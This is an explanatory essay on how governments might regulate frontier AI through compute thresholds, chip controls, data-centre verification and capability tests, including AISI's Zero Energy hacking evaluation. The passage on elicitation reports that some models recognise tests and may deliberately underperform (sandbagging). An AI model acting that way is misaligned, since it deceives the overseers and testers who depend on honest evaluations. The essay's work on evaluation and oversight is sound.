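Scott Alexander's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) argues that Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China to regulate AI jointly, would not create a surveillance state. Chip factories, large buyers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections. Data centres that train AI would also have to publish the size of their training runs and be able to prove what code they were running. Alexander compares this to the American rules on addictive medicines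 such as Xanax, which impose a lot of paperwork on factories and pharmacies but haven't turned the country into a police state.

He thinks home computers would be left alone mainly because they are so bad at this work. A specialised AI chip such as Nvidia's H100 costs about $40,000, so a cheaper device doesn't contain one. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers. Even with specialised AI chips, the largest successful training run spread across different places has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale.

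Alexander concedes one exception. If factories were on course to make about twice as many consumer devices as now, which he expects by the mid-2030s at current growth rates, the plan's supporters might want to limit production through tradable permits, or redesign the chips so that they couldn't train AI. He describes the permits as a tax. They might make laptops more expensive, but nobody would need a licence for one.

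A critic of strict chip controls, who had advised the federal government on its chip export rules, contrasted AI chips with uranium. A government can control uranium without monitoring the people who use the electricity it generates, but AI chips are themselves a general-purpose technology, so controlling them closely means learning what many legitimate users are doing. The critic spent months looking for a technical mechanism that would identify only the risky work and protect everyone else's privacy, and concluded that there probably wasn't one. The critic accepted some export controls and identity checks on buyers, but thought a stricter system would give dangerous power to whoever ran it.

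The two arguments are largely about different users. Alexander is writing about computers that people own, and he seems right that today's laptops are safe. The critic's point applies to people and organisations that use chips in a data centre, such as a hospital analysing scans or a company running a private chatbot. Plan A would affect them, because an inspector checking that a data centre isn't secretly training a model needs some evidence of what it is doing instead.

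*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a way to collect that evidence. An AI company would log the chip-hours, user and other details of every computing job. AI and human reviewers would then sort the jobs into those that improve AI capabilities and those that don't, and the company would publish the totals after an outside auditor had checked them. Dean and Larsen admit that they can't define capability work precisely and that many cases are borderline. They think extra safeguards could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat.

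That figure is their own estimate. The method relies on records and auditors, so it doesn't refute the critic's conclusion about technical mechanisms, but it may still be good enough for a handful of large companies. It would also reduce customers' privacy. The logs would identify customers by their account keys, and would include their conversations with the model unless the company had agreed to keep no data. Alexander would answer, correctly but not very reassuringly, that AI companies already watch their users' chats for signs of violence.

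Inspectors also have to find unregistered data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a review of eight proposals for international agreements, reports that satellites can reliably spot data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. The example chatbot's 30,000 chips would be hard to hide, but a thousand chips could sit in an ordinary-looking building, and inspectors would have to search far more places to find them. The review considers only specialised AI chips and leaves open whether consumer hardware could be used to break the rules.

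## How training thresholds are outgrown and avoided

Even if every developer accurately reports how many operations it used in training, a regulator can still examine the wrong models. Researchers keep finding more efficient ways to train, so the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year. Developers can also legally design a model to stay under the threshold. Some may hide a training run or report a false total, but any law that relies on companies' own records has that problem.

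### From 10^26 to 10^25 in fifteen months

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (December 2025) put models' scores on many different tests onto a single scale, so that they could compare models from different years. They estimate that the training operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall about sixfold a year. If a model first shows some ability at 10^26 operations, the number that a developer needs to match it t years later is:

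operations needed = 10^26 / 6^t

This reaches 10^25 when 6^t = 10, so t is about 1.29 years, or fifteen months. The costs below again assume $2 per chip-hour.

| Time since the ability first appeared | Operations needed | Cost of the computing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | $110 million |
| 1 year | 1.7 × 10^25 | $19 million |
| 15 months | 10^25 | $11 million |
| 2 years | 2.8 × 10^24 | $3.1 million |
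| 3 years | 4.6 × 10^23 | $510,000 |

The rate is uncertain. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), an earlier paper by Ho and a different group, estimated that the requirement halved roughly every eight months. At that pace the same drop takes 27 months, which is still less time than the EU took to go from the first draft of the AI Act to the final text.

If the sixfold trend continued for a little over five years, the time a home computer would need to train the example chatbot would fall from 14,000 years to one year. This extrapolation is shaky, because some of the savings come from methods that help mainly in very large runs, and the model would still have to fit into the computer's memory. But it makes Togelius's warning about laptops seem less remote.

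### Most Claude models are below California's threshold

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*). In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan wrote that these included models that had advanced the frontier, and that public estimates of their training computation had usually been too high.

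On a plain reading, those models are not "frontier models" under California's law, which sets its threshold at 10^26. If Anthropic had trained even one model above the threshold, it would still have the duties that apply to the company. The duties that apply to each new frontier model, such as publishing a report at release, would not cover its models below the threshold.

The figure includes reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, according to a clarification on Twitter cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on LessWrong. The post treats this as very bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters of chips. Plan A, the proposed agreement between the United States and China, would let researchers publish better training methods on the assumption that inspectors were monitoring every cluster large enough to use them dangerously.

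More efficient training could let developers use clusters too small for satellites to spot reliably. The smallest cluster that satellites can reliably spot has roughly ten thousand chips, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Ten thousand H100 chips running at half their top speed perform 10^26 operations in about 230 days. A thousand chips in an ordinary-looking building would need more than six years for the same run. But if the computing needed for a given result fell sixfold each year, then after another fifteen months they could match the result in 230 days.

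"Most" is an important qualification, though. A commenter replied to backslashN that the statement could be true even if Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26. If they did, the threshold may still cover the strongest current model while missing many models just behind it.

### Why one total is hard to interpret

A government could lower its threshold from time to time to keep up with more efficient training, but Epoch AI and Google DeepMind's policy writers argue in a joint 2025 article that this probably won't be enough, because the stages of training have also changed. When the EU was drafting its Act, pre-training took 90–99% of the operations. Developers now get much of a model's ability from other stages, and the article describes three problems with counting the operations from every stage.

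Some training operations add more ability than others. OpenAI's o1 model was probably based on GPT-4o, but it had extra training in working through problems step by step and could also take longer over each answer. In Epoch AI's comparison of the two models, the score rose from 48% to 77% on a set of graduate-level science questions and from 50% to 95% on hard competition mathematics. OpenAI has not published the training figures, but Epoch AI's best guess is that the extra training took less than a tenth of the operations of GPT-4o's pre-training, and that using the same number of operations for more pre-training would have changed almost nothing.

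DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a Chinese model, improved from 10% to 71% on a difficult mathematics exam during reinforcement learning that used a fifth as many operations as pre-training. California and the EU both count reinforcement learning operations, but give them the same weight as any others. Weighting them differently would require knowing how much ability each stage adds per operation, which nobody can calculate reliably, partly because the stages affect each other.

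Developers also spend operations on things that older rules ignored. For example, they train separate reward models to grade the main model's answers during reinforcement learning. Microsoft's phi-4 learned largely from text written by GPT-4o, and producing that text took about a quarter of phi-4's pre-training computing budget. The 2023 American order didn't count operations used to produce such text. The EU's rules do count them if the text is private, and might cover reward models too.

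Finally, what people can do with a model depends on the software around it. Anthropic's Claude Code gives a Claude model access to programming tools and files, which makes it much better at programming without any further training. A threshold based on training operations doesn't reflect this improvement, because adding tools doesn't change the number of operations used in training.

### Operations after training

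The gap is widest for inference, or running the trained model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares three schemes that use or resemble training thresholds: the EU's Act, the revoked American order and Britain's non-statutory approach. None attaches a duty to inference. The comparison leaves out the American states, but California's and New York's thresholds also count only training.

At two operations per parameter for each token, the example chatbot uses 10^15 operations to write a 1,000-token answer. If a user has it write 10,000 answers to one hard question and keeps the best, the process takes 10^19 operations and may give a far better result than a single attempt, particularly if a computer can check the answers. But 10^19 operations is less than a millionth of what it took to train the model, and the model's weights haven't changed.

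Ansari suggests that an ability that needs 10^26 training operations in a model that answers at once might need only 10^24 in one that uses much more computation per question. These figures are illustrative, not measured. With such a trade-off, a developer could stay below both the European and the Californian thresholds without giving up the ability, provided that its users could pay for the extra inference.

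A second threshold for inference would be awkward to design. If it counted everything a model did in a year, popularity alone could trigger it, since ten billion ordinary answers from the example chatbot come to 10^25 operations. If it counted the operations behind each answer, somebody would have to monitor individual requests, which is much more intrusive than asking how long a company trained its model. An inference threshold would also have to apply to different companies, since the company that runs a model is often not the one that trained it.

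Ansari rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and finds that companies already sell or use the basic technology for fifteen of them. None is adequate against a government that runs the model itself. This is a serious limit for a treaty but a lesser one for a domestic law aimed at a few American cloud companies.

### The number of models above the threshold

Some capable models fall below a fixed threshold, but companies also keep training larger ones. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will exceed the European and American thresholds by the end of 2028.

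| Threshold | Models above it in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 operations | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

They assumed that the computing available for AI would grow about fourfold a year, and that companies would use 30–40% of it to train models for release. They then divided that share among models of different sizes in the proportions they found for 2017 to 2023. The forecast includes some models that the EU won't regulate, because they will be available only in China or won't be general-purpose. The starting figures rely on outsiders' estimates, and Kaplan's remark suggests that some are too high.

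Even half the median would be a lot of work for a regulator that had planned for a dozen models. Kumar and Manning therefore also considered a threshold that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the computing power of the largest training run so far. It would cover a fairly steady number of new models each year, about 14 to 16.

A moving threshold keeps the workload manageable, but it lets models escape sooner as training becomes more efficient. Suppose the threshold is a tenth of the largest run, which takes 10^26 operations today. If the largest run grows 4.5-fold a year, the threshold rises from 10^25 to 4.5 × 10^25 in a year, while the operations needed to match today's best model fall to 1.7 × 10^25. A new model that matched today's best would fall below the threshold after about eight months, compared with fifteen months if the threshold were fixed.

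Whether this is a defect depends on the danger. A regulator who mainly wants early warning of new abilities should look at the largest runs, wherever they are. But a model that can help someone make a virus doesn't become safe because a better model exists, although defences against it may have improved by then.

### Chips made to fit the rules

American export controls on AI chips show what can happen when a company designs a product around a published number. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the successor to the bureau that ran the encryption controls, began to require licences for selling the most powerful chips to China. A chip needed a licence if it met two conditions:

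- a processing score of at least 4,800
- a speed of at least 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips

The score is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 can perform 624 trillion eight-bit operations per second, so its score is 624 × 8 = 4,992. Its links run at 600 gigabytes per second, so it met both conditions. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same score but slower links. In 2023 it made a version of its newer chip, the H100, with slower links and called it the H800.

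| Nvidia chip | Processing score | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | Licence for China under the 2022 rule? | Under the 2023 rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Not yet on sale | No, until April 2025 |

Nvidia broke no rule by doing this. The government had chosen link speed because training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, so slower links should have made the chips much less useful for training. But engineers found ways around the slower links. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. One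 of the strongest openly available models of its time was therefore also well below the EU's threshold.

In October 2023 the bureau dropped the condition about links, so a score of 4,800 was enough by itself to require a licence. It also added a measure of density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, to stop companies from replacing one controlled chip with several smaller ones. A chip with a score of 1,600 or more needed a licence if its density was at least 5.92. Milder controls applied to some chips below these limits.

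The revised score also covered a gaming card, the RTX 4090, so Nvidia made a slower version of it for China, along with the H20 for data centres. The milder controls began at a score of 2,400 for chips of ordinary density, and at a density of 3.2 for chips with lower scores. The H20 was below both limits, with a score of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. Its memory was faster than the H100's, which made it good at running trained models. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, warned that if a company redesigned a chip around the limit to let China do AI, she would control the new chip the next day. The government did not require a licence for the H20 until April 2025.

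Developers have less incentive to avoid a training threshold than Nvidia had to avoid limits on its chips. Nvidia stood to lose billions of dollars in sales, while a developer who crosses 10^25 operations mostly has to do more tests and paperwork. No developer seems to have admitted to stopping a training run just short of a legal threshold. The incentive could grow if the duties became much heavier, for example if developers who crossed the threshold had to wait for permission to release a model.

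The chip rules also suggest that changing the number may not be enough. The A800 and H800 were not covered because the controls applied only to chips with fast links, so the bureau dropped that condition and measured something else. A legislature whose threshold counts training operations might also have to change what it measures if developers moved most of the computing out of training.

### Distillation and New York's clause

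Distillation is an obvious way to move computing out of a model's own training run. A developer first trains a large model, the teacher, and then trains a smaller one, the student, to imitate it. Given the words "The largest planet is", the teacher might assign a probability of 97% to "Jupiter" and 2% to "Saturn". Training adjusts the student's weights so that it produces similar probabilities. The teacher's probabilities contain more information than the single correct word. A developer who can't see the probabilities from a rival's model can still train on its written answers.

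Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early student model that kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 40% fewer parameters. Training it took 3% of the computation used to train the teacher. Meta later used distillation for the small and medium versions of Llama 4. Companies use distillation mainly because small models are cheaper and faster to run, so a company can end up below a threshold without trying to avoid it.

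Suppose the example chatbot, which has 500 billion parameters, generates 5 trillion tokens of private data to train a student model with 50 billion parameters.

| Step | Operations | Does the EU count it for the student? |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 1.5 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Running the teacher to produce the data | 5 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Training the teacher | 4.5 × 10^25 | No |

The student's official total is 6.5 × 10^24, which is below 10^25. With the teacher's training included, it would be about eight times higher.

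Counting the teacher's computing in full would add the large model's total to that of every small model that learned from it, even one that runs on a phone and only summarises emails. New York's legislature took a middle course in the RAISE bill, which it passed in June 2025. The bill defined a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train. The definition also included any model made by distilling such a model, if the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million.

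At $2 per chip-hour, $5 million buys about 4.5 × 10^24 operations, so the clause would have applied to some student models trained with less than a twentieth of the computation set by the main threshold. The cost requirement excluded the email summariser. The clause also defined distillation as producing a smaller model with "similar or equivalent capabilities", so it no longer depended on computation alone, and a court might have had to compare what the two models could do.

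The clause had at least two gaps. First, it applied only to students of a model that met the main threshold, so it would not have covered a student of a student. Second, most of the bill's duties fell on developers that had spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models, so a start-up that made one distilled model for $6 million would have had a frontier model but almost no duties. The clause would therefore mainly have stopped large companies from treating their distilled models as exempt.

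### The dispute over a federal threshold

In the autumn of 2026, Americans began arguing about whether a national law should set its threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's. Anthropic had said in June that governments should have legal authority to block dangerous AI models (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). In October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress.

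*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a draft under which registered evaluators would check developers' models and report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department could then ask a court to block a model, but only for a few kinds of catastrophe. Safety campaigners attacked the draft as too weak, while David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, objected that it covered too many companies.

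Sacks wrote that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He repeated the objection on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had appealed for a federal law to address risks such as biological attacks and the loss of human control over AI. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* puts today's leading models at about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold of 10^25. Sacks also argues that the rules would create fixed costs, which rich laboratories can absorb more easily than smaller competitors.

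He is right about fixed costs. If an outside evaluation cost $1 million, it would add about 9% to the price of a training run at 10^25 operations but only about 0.1% at 10^27. Anthropic, a rich laboratory, would gain from that difference whatever its motives. How much it would gain depends on the price of evaluations, and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Stanciuc's readers to expect unlicensed evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Start-ups would then pay little for checks that gave the public little protection.

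Sacks's phrase "most of Silicon Valley" is harder to defend, because most AI start-ups build products on other companies' models and never train a model with anywhere near 10^25 operations. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 165 models worldwide will be above that threshold by the end of 2028, and one company often trains several. But Sacks said "eventually". A training run at the threshold now costs about $11 million. If the price per operation fell by 40% a year, the same run would cost about $2.4 million in three years, which many start-ups could afford.

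Kaplan's figures, which he published four days after Sacks's November remarks, are the best argument for the lower threshold of 10^25. A federal threshold of 10^26 would have missed most of the 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier. The figures also cast doubt on the claim that 10^25 is a hundred times below the leading models. This may be true of the very largest, but many models near the top are within a factor of ten of 10^25.

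Both sides have identified a real error. A threshold of 10^26 operations would miss strong models from rich companies, while one of 10^25 would cover weaker models from companies with little money. No single threshold avoids both errors, because a strong model and a weak one can take the same number of operations to train. Exempting companies with low revenue would meet most of Sacks's objection without raising the threshold, but it would also exempt a small company that had found an unusually efficient way to train a dangerous model.

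### Changing the number or lowering its importance

Two years earlier, the computer scientist Sara Hooker had made a more basic criticism in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between computation and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for any fixed threshold to work. She found no justification for choosing 10^25 or 10^26 in the policies that used them. No model released at the time had crossed the American threshold, so she thought the policy was aimed at unknown future dangers and neglected the known harms of models already in use.

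Her evidence includes small models that beat much larger ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. But the gap in training operations is smaller than the gap in parameters, because the Llama model was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion. Falcon has over 22 times as many parameters but took only about five times as many operations to train. The comparison is still evidence against a fixed threshold, since Meta's model came out just seven months after Falcon, but it is much weaker evidence than the difference in size suggests.

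Hooker recommends a threshold that adjusts automatically to a percentile of the models released each year. Officials would not have to choose a number, but the result would depend on which models they counted. For example, the top 5% of 1,000 models is 50. If hobbyists released another 9,000 small models, the top 5% would be 500, even though nobody had built a more dangerous one. Hooker also proposes replacing the count of computing operations with an index of several measures, which would be harder to outgrow but also harder for developers to calculate before training.

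Dean Ball, who wrote the Carnegie paper on entity-based regulation with Ketan Ramakrishnan, concludes from similar evidence that the trigger should instead be a company's total spending on AI research. If ability can come from reinforcement learning, inference or whatever researchers think of next, a law that describes one model's training will keep falling behind. Total spending includes all of these activities, so it doesn't matter which of them produced the ability. It also changes more slowly than training methods do. The weakness is again that a trigger based on spending would miss an efficient newcomer until it had become large.

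The simplest response to these critics is to update the threshold, which some laws already allow, but it is hard to decide whether to raise or lower it. To keep covering an ability that first appeared at 10^26 operations, a regulator would have to lower the threshold to 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 4.6 × 10^23 after three, by which time it would also cover a huge number of ordinary models. Keeping the number of regulated models steady would instead require raising the threshold.

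California may be moving towards relying less on a compute threshold. In November 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations that include baseline safety standards for all AI companies. Taken literally, these standards would apply no matter how few operations a company used, and Sacks's objection about start-ups would be much stronger against them than against a threshold of 10^25 operations.

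The more convincing reply is to use the count only as a filter, as Heim and Koessler propose. Epoch AI, despite its criticisms, agrees that the count could help identify which models deserve scrutiny, partly because new abilities will probably keep appearing first in models that take the most computation. If the filter catches a harmless model, its developer has to submit a notification and run some tests, which is tolerable if the tests are cheap.

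A threshold used as a filter can also give regulators some warning of dangerous models that will later fall below it. On the sixfold estimate, an ability that first appears at 10^26 operations takes about fifteen months to become achievable below the EU's threshold. Regulators could use that time to find the ability by testing the large models and to prepare for models that reach it with less computing power. California would have almost no warning, because its threshold is 10^26 operations.

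## Thresholds set by what a model can do

Regulators count training operations mainly as a proxy for ability, so a law could base its threshold on ability directly. Under a capability threshold, duties begin once someone has shown that a model can do a stated thing, such as break into a well-defended computer network without human help. The number of training operations and the choice of algorithm make no difference.

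Most thresholds of this kind are in AI companies' own safety policies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have each published one, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. A typical threshold is "the ability to significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, grades dangerous abilities as "High" or "Critical". In the April 2025 version, a model was Critical for hacking if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it could plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

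### From a sentence to a test

A developer can't apply sentences like these without a test, a pass mark, somebody to run the test and a date by which to run it. The Frontier Model Forum describes three common kinds of test:

- **Relative assessment:** Testers give the new model standard sets of questions, called benchmarks, and compare its scores with those of an older model that the company already considers safe. If the new model is consistently worse at biology, they infer that it adds no biological danger.
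- **Bottleneck assessment:** Experts identify a skill that stops most people from causing the harm, such as practical laboratory technique. Testers then check whether the model can make up for the lack of it.
- **Threat simulation:** Testers rehearse a large part of the attack. For a biological weapon, novices attempt a simulated version of the main steps, some with the model's help and some without, and the testers compare how often each group succeeds.

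The pass mark is often the hardest part to settle. Suppose 8 out of 40 novices complete the simulation without the model, and 16 out of 40 do so with it. The success rate rises from 20% to 40%, but with groups this small, the true improvement could plausibly be between almost nothing and 40 percentage points. Even if the testers knew the exact figure, someone would still have to decide whether it counted as "significant" help.

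Testers cannot responsibly ask novices to make a real pathogen, so they give them harmless tasks that need similar skills. A capability test is therefore also a proxy for the danger, though usually a much closer one than a count of arithmetic operations.

### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI rated its model GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical for hacking when it launched the model in November 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had tried a pre-release version on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. The case has all the parts of a capability threshold:

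| Part | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|
| Ability | Attacking well-defended systems without human help |
| Test | Breaking into Zero Energy |
| Pass mark | No fixed score; OpenAI judged whether the model met its description |
| Tester | OpenAI, with AISI testing separately |
| Date | AISI tested from 10 to 13 November, OpenAI launched the model about a week later, and AISI published on 1 December |

Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and unlike AISI's earlier networks, it had no weak point for models to find. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. The median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and one took just over five hours and cost about $50. The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 attempts that it finished, at a median cost of $429. An older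 model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

Twelve successes out of 12 are strong evidence about this network. If the model's true success rate were below about 78%, it would succeed 12 times in a row less than 5% of the time. The evidence about other networks is weaker, because Zero Energy had no staff trying to stop the attack and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. OpenAI's 2025 definition also referred to "many" real systems, but this was one simulated system. Even so, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes models finding routes that nobody had placed there for them, and the institute said the results supported OpenAI's rating.

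The rating did not keep the model off the market. AISI had switched off the safeguards meant to stop the public from using GPT-6.2 Astra this way, so its results measure the model's ability rather than what an ordinary customer can get it to do.

### Why ability is an attractive trigger

A capability threshold avoids most of the loopholes in a threshold based on the number of training operations. A small model that learned hacking from a larger one would cross it at the same level of skill as the larger model, however little computing power its training used. A model that became dangerous through reinforcement learning would also cross it, as would one that became dangerous because somebody gave it better software tools, provided that the testers used the same tools. An expert system with hand-written rules would also count if it could do the same damage.

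A threshold based on capabilities excludes harmless computing by definition. A weather simulation can't break into a network, however much computing power it uses. The legislature therefore wouldn't need to exempt weather forecasts, chess programs or video games, and nobody would have to argue about whether logistic regression is AI.

A capability threshold covers useful models too, because the skill that lets a criminal break into a company's network also lets the company find and repair the weak point. The threshold separates models that could do harm from those that couldn't, while other rules govern what their owners do.

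A capability threshold also doesn't settle who has to test. If only dangerous models had to be tested, a developer would have to test a model to find out whether testing was compulsory. Heim and Koessler's first filter, a count of operations, would avoid this problem. A relative assessment could also serve as a filter, using cheap, automatic benchmarks to clear models well behind the strongest ones.

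### What the testers manage to bring out

Passing a test proves that a model has an ability, but a model with that ability may still fail if testers write poor instructions, withhold a useful tool or stop too early. Testers use the term "elicitation" for the work of bringing out a model's full ability.

Testers can also miss a capability by chance. Suppose a model can break into a certain network once in 20 attempts. It has a 54% chance of failing 12 times in a row (0.95^12), so testers who made 12 attempts could easily conclude that it can't break in. A criminal who made 100 attempts would have a 99% chance of at least one success. At $168 per attempt, 100 attempts would cost about $17,000.

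The amount of inference computing that testers allow can change the result even more. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured how models' success changed with the number of tokens they could use on each task. About 8% of the institute's small hacking tasks needed at least 10 million tokens, and some needed up to 50 million. On programming benchmarks, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%. No model completed The Last Ones, an earlier simulated network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

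AISI also measured time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete, measured by the hours a skilled person would need. The figures below are for hacking tasks that the model has an 80% chance of completing.

| | 2.5 million tokens per task | 50 million tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| One recent model | About 40 minutes | About 4 hours |
| The strongest models | About 2 hours | About 14 hours |

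If a law covered models that could do eight-hour hacking tasks, the strongest models would be exempt when tested with a small token budget and covered when tested with a larger one, so the law would have to specify the budget as well as the task. A regulator that tested with a small budget would also underestimate the speed of progress, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. AISI found that the trend in capability among models from the past year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

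No single token budget is obviously right for testing a model. AISI treats a score as a lower bound if it is still rising with the budget, and is trying to work out how many tokens testers need before scores level off. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model's score levelled off within the usual budget. Extra tokens seem to help most when a model can check its own work by running code or trying an attack, so choosing a budget is a particular problem for tests of hacking.

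The same study found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the set. This weakens the case for relying on overall scores, because a model that scores lower on average could still be better at the one task that matters, and a broad comparison of models might miss this.

Companies may also have a reason to test weakly, since a strong result can delay a product or oblige them to add safeguards. They needn't be dishonest to do so, because a small testing budget and simple instructions also save money. Some models can recognise a test and may behave differently during it. The Frontier Model Forum advises testers to check whether a low score reflects a lack of ability, a refusal to answer or deliberate underperformance, which it calls sandbagging. A statute can't assume that testers will always be able to tell which of these occurred.

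### Tests that become too easy

According to Epoch AI, a benchmark typically stops being useful within one to three years because the best models get nearly everything right. The EU took more than three years to turn its first draft of the AI Act into the final text. A benchmark named in that draft might have been obsolete before the law took effect.

Measurements also become less precise when a test is too easy for the model. In early 2026 METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, meaning that it would succeed half the time on software tasks that take a person that long. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model, so the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If a law had set its threshold at 24 hours, nobody could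 have shown whether the model was above or below it.

METR has since added harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) put the time horizons of the best public models at up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and estimated that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace they grow tenfold in a year, so a threshold that only the strongest model met in January would cover many ordinary models by the following January.

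Some abilities are hard to score. One of METR's newer tasks required models to design tests for AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which cites MIT Technology Review. A computer can check whether a program runs or a password works, but only people can currently judge whether a research plan is any good. Their judgement is slow, and two experts may disagree. This matters because AI research is one of the abilities that companies monitor under their safety policies.

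Epoch AI tries to address the problem of obsolete tests with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale. Suppose an old model and a middling one were both scored on an easy test, and the middling one and a new one were both scored on a hard test. A statistician can then use the middling model's two scores to compare the old model with the new one, even though those two have no test in common. Epoch AI uses each model's best score on each benchmark and leaves out models with fewer than four scores.

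A rise in the index from 130 to 140 doesn't necessarily represent the same gain as a rise from 140 to 150, because the spacing depends on the statistical model. An average can also hide one dangerous skill among many mediocre ones. Some benchmarks also contain mistakes. Epoch AI gives an error rate of 43% for the three easier tiers in the first version of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, so it rescales the scores to count about 57% as full marks. If a law had set a pass mark of 60% on that test before rescaling, even a mathematician who solved every problem correctly would have failed.

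### Results that arrive after training

Even during training, tests on an early version of a model may be uninformative until the later stages. By the time the results are informative enough to act on, the developer has spent the money for training, somebody could steal the weights, and staff may already be using the model for research.

One answer is to require a waiting period. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed that companies wait a set number of days after training before using their most advanced new models for AI research, according to Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026). This would give testers some time, but it wouldn't stop anyone from making the model.

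A threshold could also use a measurement taken during training, such as pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. For each token, let p be the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is the average of −ln p, where ln is the natural logarithm, so better predictions give a lower loss.

| Probability the model gave to the correct token | −ln p |
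|---|---|
| 90% | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.69 |
| 15% | 1.90 |

The average of these three is 0.90. Engineers sometimes report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss, or about 2.5 here. This means that the model's predictions are, on average, about as good as a guess among 2.5 equally likely tokens.

Loss, which measures how well a model predicts text, falls between a count of operations and a capability test. It reflects improvements from more efficient training methods, which a count of operations misses, and it doesn't depend on clever instructions or a large token budget. But accurate text prediction is not itself the concern, and a regulator can't tell from a loss of 0.90 whether a model can help somebody make a weapon.

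### OpenAI's proposal to limit loss

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that AI companies use loss, among other measurements, to set common limits on development. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. Companies would agree not to pass the limits until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One such milestone could be a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

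Pachocki expects major new abilities to appear at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's scale, but says he doesn't know what they will be and that companies may not be testing for them. This is the best argument for the proposal, because a capability threshold covers only dangers that somebody has thought to describe, whereas a limit on loss would also apply to a model with abilities nobody foresaw.

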